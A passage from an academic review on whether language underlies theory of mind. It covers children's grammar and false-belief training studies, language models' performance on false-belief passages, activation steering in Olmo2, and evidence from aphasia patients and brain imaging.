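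Children's skill with complements might just reflect good general language ability, as de Villiers and de Villiers acknowledge. Relative clauses, as in "the dog that chased the cat", can help test this because they also put one clause inside another but do not report anyone's view. Smith, Apperly and White found that three- and four-year-olds who were better with relative clauses also did better on false-belief tasks, according to *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*. This suggests that skill with complex sentences in general may be what matters.

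### Teaching children the grammar

Training experiments are a better test of cause. In *The Influence of Language on Theory of Mind*, Hale and Tager-Flusberg (2003) randomly assigned 60 preschoolers who had failed tests of both false belief and complements to training on false belief, complements or relative clauses. The complement group improved on both complements and theory-of-mind tasks, whereas the relative-clause group made no progress in theory of mind. The false-belief group improved in theory of mind but not on complements, so children can make progress without this grammar.

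In *The role of language in the development of false belief understanding* (2003), Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello gave three-year-olds three training sessions. Some children handled deceptive objects, such as a candle that looked like an apple, while the experimenter said very little, and their understanding of false beliefs did not improve. Children improved when the experimenter talked about what the object looked like and what it really was, even without mental-state terms. They also improved when they heard sentences with complement clauses about ordinary objects, and they improved most when the training combined deceptive objects with both kinds of language. Researchers in Girona, Spain, later found that discussing deceptive objects helped but complement clauses about ordinary objects did not.

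Thomsen and colleagues point out serious flaws in this research. By their count, Hale and Tager-Flusberg's complement group heard only two genuine complements, because most of the training sentences quoted people directly. The group that was meant to hear no complements in Lohmann and Tomasello's study apparently heard one 16 times, in "Let's hear what he says". The false-belief tests in both studies also used complements, as in "What did you think was in the box?", so training may have helped children understand the test questions rather than false beliefs.

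Thomsen and colleagues avoided these problems in an experiment with 76 English three-year-olds. All the children did the same activities, such as exploring a banana-shaped bar of soap with a puppet who mistook it for a banana. One group heard simple clauses ("That's a banana"), another heard first-person complements ("I think that that's a banana"), and a third heard third-person complements ("He thinks that that's a banana"). None of the five false-belief questions before and after training contained a complement. Children averaged 1.97 correct answers before training and 2.29 afterwards.

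The first-person group improved more than the simple-clause group, by an estimated 0.35 points per question (p = 0.02). The estimate for the third-person group was 0.21, which was not significant, and the two complement groups did not differ reliably. The 0.35 applies to a child who scored zero on the study's 32-point complement test before training, and the advantage shrank by about 0.03 with each additional point. Children scored about 10 on average, which leaves an advantage of about 0.05. The result is therefore evidence that the training helps children who have barely begun to learn complements, but little evidence that it helps the average child, although Thomsen and colleagues regard it as strong support for a causal effect of complements. The first-person sentences may have helped because the puppet used them to admit a mistake ("I thought that it was a banana"), which is not how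 parents normally use "I think".

### Evidence from German and Chinese

German uses the same type of clause after "want" as after "think". For example, *Mutter will, dass Andreas ins Bett geht* literally means "Mother wants that Andreas goes to bed". In 2003, Josef Perner and colleagues found that German-speaking children understood such sentences earlier than those with "think" or "say", and that understanding them was unrelated to false-belief scores. Mastering the syntax is therefore not enough for understanding false beliefs. De Villiers can fairly reply that Andreas going to bed is something his mother wants to happen, not a claim that could already be false, but this reply concedes that the verb's meaning matters as well as the syntax.

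In Chinese, the verb's meaning may matter more than the grammar of complements for understanding false belief. Him Cheung and colleagues tested Cantonese-speaking children on a verb that means "wrongly think". They told the children, for example, that May wrongly thought Mary had gone, and asked whether Mary had gone. Children's understanding of this verb was the best predictor of their false-belief scores, and their understanding of complements after "say" added nothing to the prediction. The finding is hard to interpret, because a child may need to understand false belief before she can understand such a verb. A Mandarin training study found that training on complements after verbs of communication improved children's understanding of false belief, but also that children could improve on false belief without improving on complements.

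### Learning a verb for something invisible

Parents can't point at a belief as they can at a cup, so it is unclear how children work out what "think" means. In 1999, Jane Gillette, Lila Gleitman and colleagues tested how much the visible scene reveals by playing adults six silent clips of mothers with their children and asking which word the mothers had said. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (Zhu, McCoy and Frank, 2025) reports that the adults identified 45% of nouns but only 15% of verbs. When they saw just the structure of the sentences, they identified 51.7% of verbs, and verbs such as "see" and "want", which were hard to guess from the clips, became the easiest. These adults already knew the verbs, so the experiment measures how much information the clips and sentence structures provide, not how children learn.

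Gleitman proposed in 1990 that children use the structure of a sentence to work out what a verb means, which is known as syntactic bootstrapping. In "Anna gorped the ball", *gorp* could mean "kick" or "throw", but in "Anna gorped that the ball was under the bed", it must mean something like "think", "say" or "notice", because verbs like "kick" can't be followed by a "that" clause. Anna Papafragou, Kimberly Cassidy and Gleitman tested this in 2007 by asking children and adults to guess the meaning of new verbs. People suggested mental verbs more often when the scene showed a false belief, but a clause after the verb was a more reliable cue, and the two together worked best.

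That still leaves the child to distinguish "think" from "want". Valentine Hacquard and Jeffrey Lidz suggest that clauses after belief verbs look like ordinary statements, whereas clauses after desire verbs don't. In English, "Mary will leave" can stand alone or follow "John thinks", but "Mary to leave" can only follow a verb like "wants". Mandarin is a difficult case because it has no tense and speakers often omit the subject. Huang and colleagues nevertheless found a clear difference in what children hear:

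| Type of clause | Contains a subject | Contains a modal, such as "might" | Contains an aspect marker, such as one for ongoing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 57.2% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| After belief verbs, including "say" and "know" | 51.3% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| After desire verbs | 5.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

They then tested whether a computer model could use such differences to sort verbs. For each possible component of a verb's meaning, such as belief or desire, the model multiplies three probabilities: that the verb has this component (*s*), that the component is active in a given use (*o*), and that it produces a certain grammatical feature, such as a subject (*p*). With only belief (B) and desire (D), the probability of seeing the feature after the verb is:

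d = 1 − (1 − s_B × o_B × p_B) × (1 − s_D × o_D × p_D)

Suppose the three values are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3 for belief, and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.05 for desire. The products are 0.144 and 0.02, so d is 1 − 0.856 × 0.98, or about 0.16. The model starts with every verb about equally likely to express belief or desire, and adjusts its values to make the sentences it is given more probable. Huang and colleagues built in the assumptions that statements express belief and commands express desire. The model therefore learns which kinds of clause go with belief and which go with desire, and classifies each verb by which kind its clauses resemble.

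After 20,000 utterances, roughly what a child might hear in a month, the model had classified "think" and "know" as belief verbs in English and "want" and "like" as desire verbs. It also classified the most common Mandarin verbs correctly, but only after Huang and colleagues gave it a bias against assigning both meanings to the same verb. Without that bias, it classified *yao* ("want") and *shuo* ("say") as verbs like "hope", which combine belief and desire.

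### Language models trained on altered speech

Zhu and colleagues trained small language models, with the RoBERTa and GPT-2 designs, on about ten million tokens of speech to children, without building in any categories of meaning. They trained some models on the original sentences and others on altered ones, in which they either shuffled the words or kept the sentence structure and replaced the words around the verb, so that "eat your supper" might become "eat your one". They then tested whether RoBERTa could fill in a missing verb and whether GPT-2 gave real sentences a higher probability than versions with a different verb.

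Shuffling harmed performance on verbs more than replacing the surrounding words did, but it harmed performance on nouns less, so shuffling is not simply more destructive. It reduced GPT-2's accuracy by nine percentage points for mental verbs but only five for physical ones. This matches the results for adults guessing words, although the physical verbs included "say", which takes the same kind of clause as "think".

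The experiment shows that the order of words in speech to children contains useful information about mental verbs, and that a system with no special preparation for language can use it. It is less clear whether the models learned what the verbs mean. Zhu and colleagues treat a verb's distribution (the contexts in which it occurs) as a proxy for its meaning, but a model could put "think" in the right place in a sentence without learning anything about what people do when they think something false.

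### Using "think" and having the concept of belief

How close a learner can get to the concept of belief by learning how words are distributed in text depends on how much of that distribution it captures. The type of clause a verb takes only distinguishes "think" and "say" from "want". But a learner could also pick up the links in text between what people have seen, what they think and want, and what they do. Functionalist philosophers hold that a belief is whatever state connects evidence and desires to actions in this way, so on their view such a learner would have most or all of the concept. De Villiers's proposal also suggests that a learner could get the concept from text, because the sentences she believes help children represent false beliefs are common there.

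However, Huang and colleagues had to give their model of Mandarin and English the category of belief, and the model learned only which verbs belong to it. If children also have the concept first and use grammar to find the word for it, a language model might learn the word without having a concept to connect it with. Even children can use "think" before they understand false belief. Most of their early complement clauses follow phrases such as "I think", which they may have learned as fixed expressions.

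This last point shows that using a word correctly in some sentences is not enough to have the concept, but it doesn't show that a learner could master every use of "think" and still lack the concept. A fairer test would leave the word out, as in "John looks for the book in the". A learner that had only learned which clauses follow "think" would have no basis for completing that sentence correctly.

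## Whether exposure to text alone produces sensitivity to beliefs

Half of the 192 passages that Trott and colleagues gave to 41 language models leave out the word "thinks", and the other half include it. Comparing the two halves helps to show whether a model follows what a character has seen or just reacts to the verb. The answer matters for the language exposure hypothesis, which can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before:

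1. A learner that has only read text can become sensitive to belief. It expects different things of a character who saw an object move and one who did not.
2. Such a learner can match people, both in how often it is right and in how much its expectations depend on what a character knows.
3. Such a learner can acquire the concept of belief and apply it wherever beliefs matter.

One successful base model is enough to establish the first claim. Establishing the second requires comparing models with people who read the same stories. The third is the hardest to test, because a model could score perfectly on one type of story by following a rule about who was in the room.

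### Testing whether a model explains people's answers

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3, then one of the most capable language models, on passages they had written. In one passage, Anna moves Sean's book from a box to a basket, either while he is in the kitchen (false belief) or in front of him, just before he goes to the kitchen (true belief). The passage ends with either "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the".

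Suppose a model gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.15 when Sean missed the move, but 0.10 and 0.40 when he saw it. The log-odds of "box" over "basket" are log₂(0.30 / 0.15) = 1 in the first case and log₂(0.10 / 0.40) = −2 in the second, so what Sean knew changes them by 3. The researchers tested whether GPT-3 showed such differences reliably across stories, after accounting for the final sentence and the order in which each passage mentions the two places.

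They also tested whether GPT-3's probabilities could explain how people answer. Suppose GPT-3 has the same log-odds for two passages, although Sean saw the move in one and missed it in the other. If people relied only on the patterns in language that GPT-3 had learned, they should say "box" about equally often for both. If instead 80% say "box" when he missed the move and 30% when he saw it (invented figures again), Sean's knowledge affects people's answers in a way that GPT-3's probabilities do not capture. To test for such an effect, the researchers predicted people's answers from GPT-3's log-odds and the wording, then checked whether adding what Sean knew improved the prediction. If it did not, GPT-3's log-odds would have accounted for the effect of belief on people's answers.

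A model could pass this test without reasoning as people do. A program that checked only whether Sean was in the room, and set its log-odds to 1 or −1 accordingly, would fully account for the effect. Failing is more informative, because it means that the model's probabilities reflect what Sean knows too weakly or too inconsistently to account for people's answers.

### What GPT-3 could and could not do

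GPT-3 was sensitive to what characters knew, but its predictions did not fully account for people's answers. It gave the correct location the higher probability in 74.5% of passages, while people were correct 82.7% of the time.

The human score depends on which participants the researchers counted. They recruited 1,156 people and excluded 513 who could not say where the object was at the start or the end. If they had kept everyone who completed the sentence with one of the two locations, people would have scored 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. Trott and colleagues prefer the higher score because most wrong answers to these control questions named neither location, which suggests that people were not paying attention. That is reasonable, but GPT-3 answered both control questions correctly for only 86% of passages, and its score includes the passages where it did not.

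The GPT-3 version in the study was also an imperfect test of exposure to text alone, because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. When the researchers let the models choose any next word, this version got 73.4% right. The largest base version, without that training, got 60.4%, and the smallest versions did no better than chance.

In 2024, Jones, Trott and Bergen, in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, added five more tasks for the same version of GPT-3:

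| Task | What the reader has to do | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Complete the final sentence about Sean | 74% | 83% |
| Nested beliefs | Choose the continuation that fits what characters know about each other's beliefs | 73% | 84% |
| Short story | Explain the feelings of a couple in a story by Hemingway | 62% | 46% |
| Strange stories | Explain why someone said something they did not mean literally | 83% | 86% |
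| Indirect requests | Decide whether "it's cold in here" is a request, when the speaker does or does not know that the heater is broken | 50% | 63% |
| "Some" | Work out how many of three pizzas have cheese in the crust, when the speaker has checked one, two or all of them and says that "some" do | 25% | 59% |
| Numbers | The same, when the speaker gives a number | 45% | 73% |

Some of these averages are misleading. GPT-3's score on the indirect-request task did not differ significantly from people's, even though it called every remark a request regardless of what the speaker knew. Its lead on the short story may reflect good reading comprehension, because people who also answered every factual question correctly averaged 57% on the questions about feelings. GPT-3 did worst on the pizza tasks, where a reader has to combine what a speaker knows with what the speaker's words suggest. People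 also found the "some" version difficult, perhaps because it is unclear whether "some" refers to the pizzas the speaker has checked or to all three.

The nested-belief task went up to seven levels, with chains such as "Anne knows that Bob believes that Charlie saw…". People stayed above chance at every level, whereas GPT-3 was no better than chance beyond the fifth. It could handle equally long chains of other relations, such as who has a class with whose sister, so the length of the chain does not explain the failure. A related paper by the same researchers, *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, reports that GPT-3 matched people up to four levels but did worse beyond that. Rivière and colleagues cite a 2026 article by Winnie Street and others that reports adult human performance by later models on such higher-order tasks.

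### Results from 41 open models

The 2026 study by Trott and colleagues gives better evidence for the first claim, because researchers know more about how the 41 models it tested were trained. Fourteen of them (34%) were sensitive to what characters knew, all in the right direction. Average accuracy was only 56.4%, but accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Versions of Olmo2 with 13 billion parameters, including the base model, did best, at about 74.5%.

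Even this base model was trained on some instruction data, which its developers mixed into the last part of pretraining. But Rivière and colleagues found that it already scored above chance before that stage. Training on text without instructions or feedback can therefore produce some sensitivity to belief.

The second claim had weaker support. None of the 41 models fully accounted for the effect of belief on people's answers, and neither did any of the seven larger models or variants, with up to 72 billion parameters, that the researchers tested separately. All seven were sensitive to what characters knew, and the best scored 73.4%.

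The models came much closer to people in their response to the word "thinks". Models and people were both more likely to choose the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after a sentence about where John looks or goes, even when John had seen the book move. The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range.

Linguists call "think" a non-factive verb because what follows it need not be true. "John thinks" can even suggest that John is wrong, since a speaker who agreed with him could have said "John knows." A model could learn this from how writers use the two verbs. People could learn it the same way, although the similar size of the effect in models and people doesn't show that they do.

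### The effect of the word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used the same passages with 17 models, in base and post-trained versions. They found that larger models did better on false-belief passages but worse on true-belief ones. Their results for Olmo2 at the end of its main pretraining show how much this depends on the final sentence:

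| Olmo2 model | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7B | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13B | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32B | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The 13B model did better than people on false-belief passages with "thinks". But it also chose the old location in 81% of the passages where the character had seen the object move, so testing it only on the false-belief passages would overstate its ability. Some four- and five-year-olds make the same mistake about a character who watches the move, leaves and returns. People in the original study also found true-belief passages somewhat harder, but the difference was far smaller than in the models.

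In the table, the 13B model chose the old location after "goes to get" in 54% of false-belief passages and 10% of true-belief ones, a difference of 44 percentage points, compared with 13 points after "thinks". For the 32B model, the difference was 58 points after "goes to get" and 33 after "thinks". These models had therefore learned something about what characters know beyond how to use "thinks", and the verb partly hid this by making the difference smaller.

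Post-training did not remove the models' difficulty with false-belief passages that lack the word "thinks". Across the models, training on instructions made these passages somewhat easier, and training for reasoning made them harder. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability of an immediate completion, so the reasoning models could not reason in writing before they answered.

The researchers then tried to change the effect from inside a model, an instruction-trained Olmo2 7B. As a model processes a passage, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each passage in pairs that differed only in the final sentence, then subtracted the "goes to get" activations from the "thinks" activations. The average difference is a direction in the space of activations, which they call a "think vector". To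 avoid carrying over details of a particular story, they calculated the vector for each story from the other 11.

Adding this vector to passages ending in "goes to get" made the model more accurate on false belief and less accurate on true belief. Subtracting it had the opposite effect on both. Subtracting it from true-belief passages with "thinks" also improved accuracy. Most of these results fit the idea that the vector pushes the model towards the old location regardless of what the character saw. The exception was that adding the vector to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" made the model slightly less accurate.

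This is evidence that the information in the vector influences the model's answers. It is weaker evidence that the information concerns thinking, because the two final sentences differ in more than the verb. Unlike "thinks the book is in the", "goes to get the book from the" suggests that Sean will get the book, which favours its real location. Kouwenhoven and colleagues recommend testing other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume". It would also help to vary the action sentence, for example with "looks for the book in the", which leaves open whether he finds it.

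### When sensitivity appears during training

Rivière and colleagues followed several Olmo2 and Pythia models through training. Pythia, an older family of open models, was trained on 299 billion tokens of text, compared with four to five trillion for Olmo2. All the Pythia models stayed at chance, even one with 12 billion parameters, as did the smallest Olmo2 model, despite its four trillion tokens. Only the 7B and 13B Olmo2 models improved, and only late in training. In these two families, therefore, neither many parameters nor a lot of text was enough on its own. The families also differ in other ways, such as their training texts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of text.

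Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared this development with the learning of grammar in Olmo2 7B. The model passed 80% on a broad test of English grammar within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false-belief passages. Pythia's training ended at about that point, which may be why its larger models never improved. Children's grammar is also well developed before they pass false-belief tasks, but the order alone does not show that models or children need grammar first.

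### From sensitivity to a concept of belief

Someone with a concept of belief should be able to apply it to any character in a story. Rivière and colleagues therefore changed the last sentence of each passage to be about the character who moved the object and so always knows where it is. Olmo2 13B tended to choose the old location after "Marta thinks", even though Marta had just moved the object. It was also more likely to choose the old location when the other character had a false belief, as if it had mixed up what the two characters knew.

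They also asked the model about the facts of each story. It learned to report the object's starting and final locations before it did well on false belief, as one would expect if tracking beliefs depends on tracking events. It could also name the character who moved the object, but when it had to complete "The person who put the shovel in the toolbox was", it tended to name the character who later moved the shovel elsewhere. Rewording the questions did not remove this error. A reader who works out John's belief from the fact that he put the shovel in the toolbox should know who put it there. These mistakes suggest that the model relied on several partly separate patterns, and count against the third claim for this model.

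Even if models passed false-belief tests more consistently, that would not convince everyone that exposure to text alone produces sensitivity to beliefs. Trott, Jones and colleagues describe three positions on what success would mean. The first is that anyone who accepts a false-belief test as evidence about infants or apes should accept it for models too. The second is that a language model cannot attribute beliefs because it has no body and no social life, so its success shows that the test is flawed. The third is that the test can be valid for people but not for models, because the two may solve it in different ways.

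The second position has the disadvantage that no behaviour could count against it. The third returns to comparing computations, as Hu and colleagues prefer. Trott, Jones and colleagues also support the philosopher Marta Halina's proposal to test many cues to what someone knows, such as closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head. By Whiten's argument from simplicity, success with all of them would be evidence against the use of a separate rule for each cue.

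### Far more words than a child hears

The best-known objection to using these models as evidence about children is that they have read far too much. Trott, Jones and colleagues cite estimates that children hear 3 to 11 million words a year. By that estimate, a child has heard 12 to 44 million words by the age of four, when many start to pass false-belief tasks:

| Learner | Words or tokens | False-belief performance |
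|---|---|---|
| Child aged four | 12–44 million | Many begin to pass |
| Child aged ten | 30–110 million | Most pass |
| GPT-3 | More than 200 billion | 74.5% after instruction training |
| Pythia 12B | 299 billion | At chance |
| Olmo2 7B, partway through training | At least 300 billion | First stays above chance |
| Olmo2 13B | 5 trillion | About 74.5% at its best |

Olmo2 7B needed thousands of times as much language as a four-year-old has heard. Tokens are usually a little shorter than words, but this difference is too small to affect the comparison much.

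The first claim survives this objection because it does not depend on how much text is needed. The objection is much stronger against the idea that children could learn about belief from language in the same way. Trott, Jones and colleagues reply that a larger network might need less text. They note that the human neocortex has roughly 850 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters, though they accept that the two are hard to compare. The Pythia results do not support this reply, because larger Pythia models did no better on the same amount of text. Children also hear language while they watch and talk to people, so they may learn more from each sentence than a model can.

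A more direct approach is to train models on about as much language as a child hears, as researchers in the BabyLM project do. Zhu and colleagues did something similar in their study of verbs, but they did not test false belief. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little data, a model's behaviour depends mostly on its design, its training algorithm and the random values it starts with. If such a model failed a false-belief test, the failure might reflect these factors more than what a child could learn from the same words.

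The results for Olmo2 and Pythia suggest that a model of the usual kind would fail after training on so little text. Researchers could learn more by comparing larger models trained on equal amounts of text, with few sentences about what people think in one group's text. If that group were just as sensitive to belief as the other, talk about minds would not explain the sensitivity.

### Larger models and undisclosed training

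The open models in these studies are small by 2026 standards, so their scores may underestimate what a learner could get from text. None of the three 2026 studies gives a score for a leading commercial model on the 192 passages. Other tests suggest such models would do well. For example, GPT-5 solved ordinary Sally–Anne stories.

But a high score from one of these systems would not show what it can learn from text alone. Developers usually do not publish how much text their systems were trained on or what it contained, and post-training adds feedback, which is arguably a form of interaction. Jones and colleagues describe results by Michal Kosinski that show how much post-training can matter. On his false-belief stories, the base version of GPT-3 scored 40% and the version trained to follow instructions scored 70%. Later models that were also trained with feedback, including GPT-4, scored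 90% or more. GPT-4 differed in other ways too, so feedback may not explain the whole improvement.

### Test stories in the training data

The 192 passages were new when GPT-3 was tested on them, but newer models might have been trained on them. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched for the passages in the published training data of Olmo2 and two other open model families. They found web pages linked to the original study, but the copies in the training data did not contain the passages, and they concluded that these models had not been trained on them. Researchers cannot make the same check for Llama, Gemma or Qwen, whose developers have not published their training data.

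However, Olmo2 had almost certainly read other versions of Sally–Anne, and could have learned from them that people in such stories usually look in the old place. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the largest model's poor scores on true belief, and suggest training models on text without such stories. A pattern learned from Sally–Anne would still come from text, so it would not count against the first claim. But learning that pattern would be a much narrower achievement than learning from stories and conversations in general how knowledge affects behaviour.

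### Success in principle and how children learn

A model that read only as much as a child and matched children's answers might still have learned in a different way. Children could have an inborn mechanism for representing beliefs, or learn mainly by watching people, and still give the answers that the model learned from text. Trott, Jones and colleagues accept this. In their view, a model's success can undermine the argument that children *must* have an inborn mechanism because nothing else could produce the behaviour, but it cannot show that children lack one.

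They also conclude, from the models' failure to fully account for people's answers, that people rely on something beyond the statistics of language. This is plausible, but the test compares people only with particular models. A better model trained on the same text might account for more, and larger models have already predicted people's answers better than smaller ones. The failure is good evidence that people use information about beliefs that GPT-3 and these open models do not capture, but weaker evidence that the information isn't in the text.

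## Language and theory of mind in aphasia and in the brain

Aphasia is an impairment of language caused by brain damage, usually from a stroke. In agrammatic aphasia, the damage mainly affects grammar. If people use grammar to reason about false beliefs, adults who lose grammar should lose that reasoning too.

Two abilities dissociate when a patient has lost one and kept the other. A patient who fails grammar tests but passes false-belief tests shows that an adult can pass false-belief tests without the grammar that patient has lost. But the grammar tests might be harder, so that moderate damage shows up on them first. Differences in difficulty cannot easily explain a double dissociation, in which other patients show the opposite pattern. A double dissociation suggests that the two abilities depend on partly separate processes in adults, but not that they developed separately. Patients who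 have lost both abilities are harder to interpret, because a single stroke can damage two separate processes.

### Passing false-belief tests without grammar

In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported the case of SA, a retired police officer who could not produce sentences, judge whether a sentence was grammatical or match sentences to pictures. *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes how the researchers taught him what they were asking. SA guessed how many balls were in a bag while they showed him a card with a thought bubble and the word "think". He then counted the balls while they showed him one with the word "really". In the test, he saw a container with unexpected contents, such as a pillbox full of buttons, and had to indicate either what another person would think was inside or what was really there. He made some mistakes but scored well above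 chance.

A second patient, MR, could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", but he correctly answered all five false-belief questions about picture stories. For one question, as in the test that Woolfe and colleagues gave deaf children, he had to say what a boy thought he had caught. Someone guessing between two answers each time would get all five right about 3% of the time.

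Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient*, tested a third patient, PH, more thoroughly. PH could not understand relative clauses or complement clauses that report someone's false belief. These are the constructions most closely linked to children's false-belief scores. But he made only one error on first-order false-belief tasks presented as silent videos.

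PH also made no errors on a second-order task, which worked like this:

1. A man shows a woman, the helper, which of two identical boxes contains a green object. Neither PH nor a second woman, the searcher, can see which box it is.
2. The helper pretends to leave. PH can see that she is still in the room, but the man and the searcher cannot.
3. The man swaps the boxes. The helper pretends to return and points to one of them.
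4. PH predicts where the searcher will look. She wrongly believes that the helper missed the swap, so she will choose the box the helper did *not* point to.

PH knew from the start that the question on every trial was where the searcher would look, so the researchers did not have to put it into words each time.

### How much language the patients had left

These cases count against the strong version of de Villiers's proposal, on which people need complement clauses to represent false beliefs at all. They are weaker evidence that adults can represent false beliefs without any language. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* points out that agrammatic patients often understand single words well and may still have inner speech. PH, for example, still understood how verbs such as "think" and "know" differ in certainty. On the paper's view,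 a better test would involve people who cannot produce meaningful language at all, for example because of chronic Wernicke's aphasia.

Some patients with impaired grammar do have trouble with false beliefs. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* reports on 14 people with a disease that gradually damages grammar. They were worse than healthy people at judging whether silent videos ended appropriately for a character with a false belief. Their ability to repeat simple and complex sentences best predicted their scores. This could mean that adults use grammar to reason about beliefs, or that the disease damages both abilities as it spreads.

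Boston University Center for Brain Recovery's *Theory of Mind Deficits in People with Post-Stroke Aphasia* describes a larger group of 44 stroke survivors. Of these, 22% were impaired on one non-verbal false-belief task and 36% on another, but neither result was significantly related to the severity of their aphasia. Most had only mild symptoms, so the study might have missed an effect of severe language loss.

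Another approach is to occupy healthy adults' capacity for language with a second task while they reason. In 2007, Ashley Newton and Jill de Villiers found that repeating speech aloud disrupted performance on a non-verbal false-belief task more than repeating rhythms did. In *Studies of adults can inform accounts of theory of mind development* (2009), Apperly, Samson and Humphreys object that the rhythm task left pauses in which people could think, and that repeating speech may have strained memory more. *Role of Two Types of Syntactic Embedding in Belief Attribution in Adults* also used two simultaneous tasks, and its results for non-autistic adults did not support the idea that they need syntax to reason about beliefs.

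### Losing theory of mind but keeping language

Gabso-Rajuan, Balaban and Friedmann (2021), in *Embedding in language and in thinking*, looked for the opposite pattern. They tested eight people who had had strokes, four with agrammatic aphasia and four with a theory-of-mind deficit. One language task contrasted "Shira said that I love coriander" with "Shira said: I love coriander". Participants had to say who loves coriander, which they could not work out from word order alone. The theory-of-mind test used 16 stories and four cartoons about second-order mental states.

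| Group | Embedded sentences | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Four people with agrammatic aphasia | 46% | 90% |
| Four people with a theory-of-mind deficit | 95% | 36% |

The researchers chose each group for its deficit, so the two low scores were expected. The high scores are more informative because they show that each ability can remain when the other is impaired. But the people with aphasia must have understood enough language to follow the stories, so the results again dissociate theory of mind from embedded clauses, not from language as a whole.

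Other patients show that belief reasoning can break down in more than one way. WBA, a man with damage to his right frontal lobe, scored below chance on a silent false-belief task because he kept choosing the object's real location. He did better when he did not know where the object was and had to find it using a clue from someone who might be mistaken. He could therefore attribute a false belief when his own knowledge did not interfere, as three-year-olds can on Leslie's account.

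Three other patients, all with damage around the left temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, failed this second kind of task even though they made no errors on control trials with similar memory demands. They also did no better than chance with out-of-date photographs, so their difficulty may have been with any representation that differs from reality, not just beliefs.

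### Finding the regions that respond to beliefs

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. A story about a false belief activates many regions, including those for reading and memory. In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher compared such stories with stories about false photographs to isolate the regions involved in thinking about minds. In the photograph stories, as in the photograph task that three-year-olds fail, the scene changes after someone has photographed it. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep an outdated representation separate from the facts, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind.

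In functional localisation, researchers first find the regions in each person's brain that respond more to one kind of story than to another, because their exact position varies between people. They then test how those regions respond to other material. *Functional Neuroimaging of Theory of Mind* (Koster-Hale and Saxe, 2013) shows that, averaged across 63 people, false-belief stories produced more activity than the comparison stories at the right and left temporo-parietal junctions and in several other areas, including the medial prefrontal cortex.

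The right temporo-parietal junction has received the most attention, but researchers dispute how specialised it is. Mitchell argues in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* that the area is not specific to thinking about minds, since tasks that make people redirect their attention also activate it. Later measurements put the peaks of activity for the two kinds of task 6 to 10 millimetres apart, which suggests that they activate neighbouring regions. The left junction also responds to false signs, such as a signpost pointing the wrong way, which fits the three patients' difficulty with photographs.

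Brain damage is better evidence than imaging of whether a region is necessary, because imaging cannot show this. *Other and Self Perspective Theory of Mind Neuroanatomically Dissociate* (Schnur, 2025) studied 48 people soon after a right-hemisphere stroke and found that damage to the right temporo-parietal junction predicted difficulty inferring another person's perspective.

### Whether the language network reasons about minds

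The brain's language regions, mostly in the left hemisphere, respond strongly when people read or hear sentences. Earlier research had suggested that these regions overlap with those for theory of mind. *No evidence of theory of mind reasoning in the human language network* (Shain, Paunov and colleagues, 2022) re-examined this overlap in 151 participants. The language regions did respond more to false-belief stories than to false-photograph stories, but Shain and colleagues attributed 84% of this effect to linguistic differences between the stories. The effect also disappeared when people watched a short animated film without speech, although the theory-of-mind regions still responded to the characters' mental states.

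*Differential Tracking of Linguistic vs. Mental State Content in Naturalistic Stimuli* reached a similar conclusion by measuring how similarly activity in each network rose and fell across 43 people who heard or watched the same material. Activity in the theory-of-mind network tracked stories and silent films about people's mental states, but tracked an explanatory text only weakly. Activity in the language network tracked spoken material more closely than silent films.

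In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue that thought does not require language, because people with severe aphasia can still reason. They also argue that language is not enough for thought, because other people have good language but impaired reasoning. Fedorenko told Scientific American that the most informative cases are people with global aphasia, who can hardly produce or understand language. Kean and colleagues (2026) used fMRI and tests of people with severe aphasia to argue that logical reasoning is separate from language, but they did not test theory of mind.

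Some critics question whether the brain has a separate language network. In a reply to an earlier review by Fedorenko and others, Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) argue that language is distributed widely across the brain. If they are right, localisation makes language look more separate from thought than it is, because it keeps only the regions that respond most selectively to language.

### Using theory of mind and acquiring it

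The most important objection is that all these adults acquired theory of mind while they had language. SA, MR and PH spoke normally for decades before their strokes. Their success shows what an adult needs to *use* theory of mind, but leaves open whether a child needs language to *acquire* it.

Apperly, Samson and Humphreys compare the development of theory of mind to building a house. A shortage of either cement or scaffolding slows the builders down, but the finished house needs only the cement. In their view, grammar may be scaffolding for theory of mind, whereas executive function is partly cement. The case of WBA shows why they include executive function, since damage to it left him unable to use an ability he still had.

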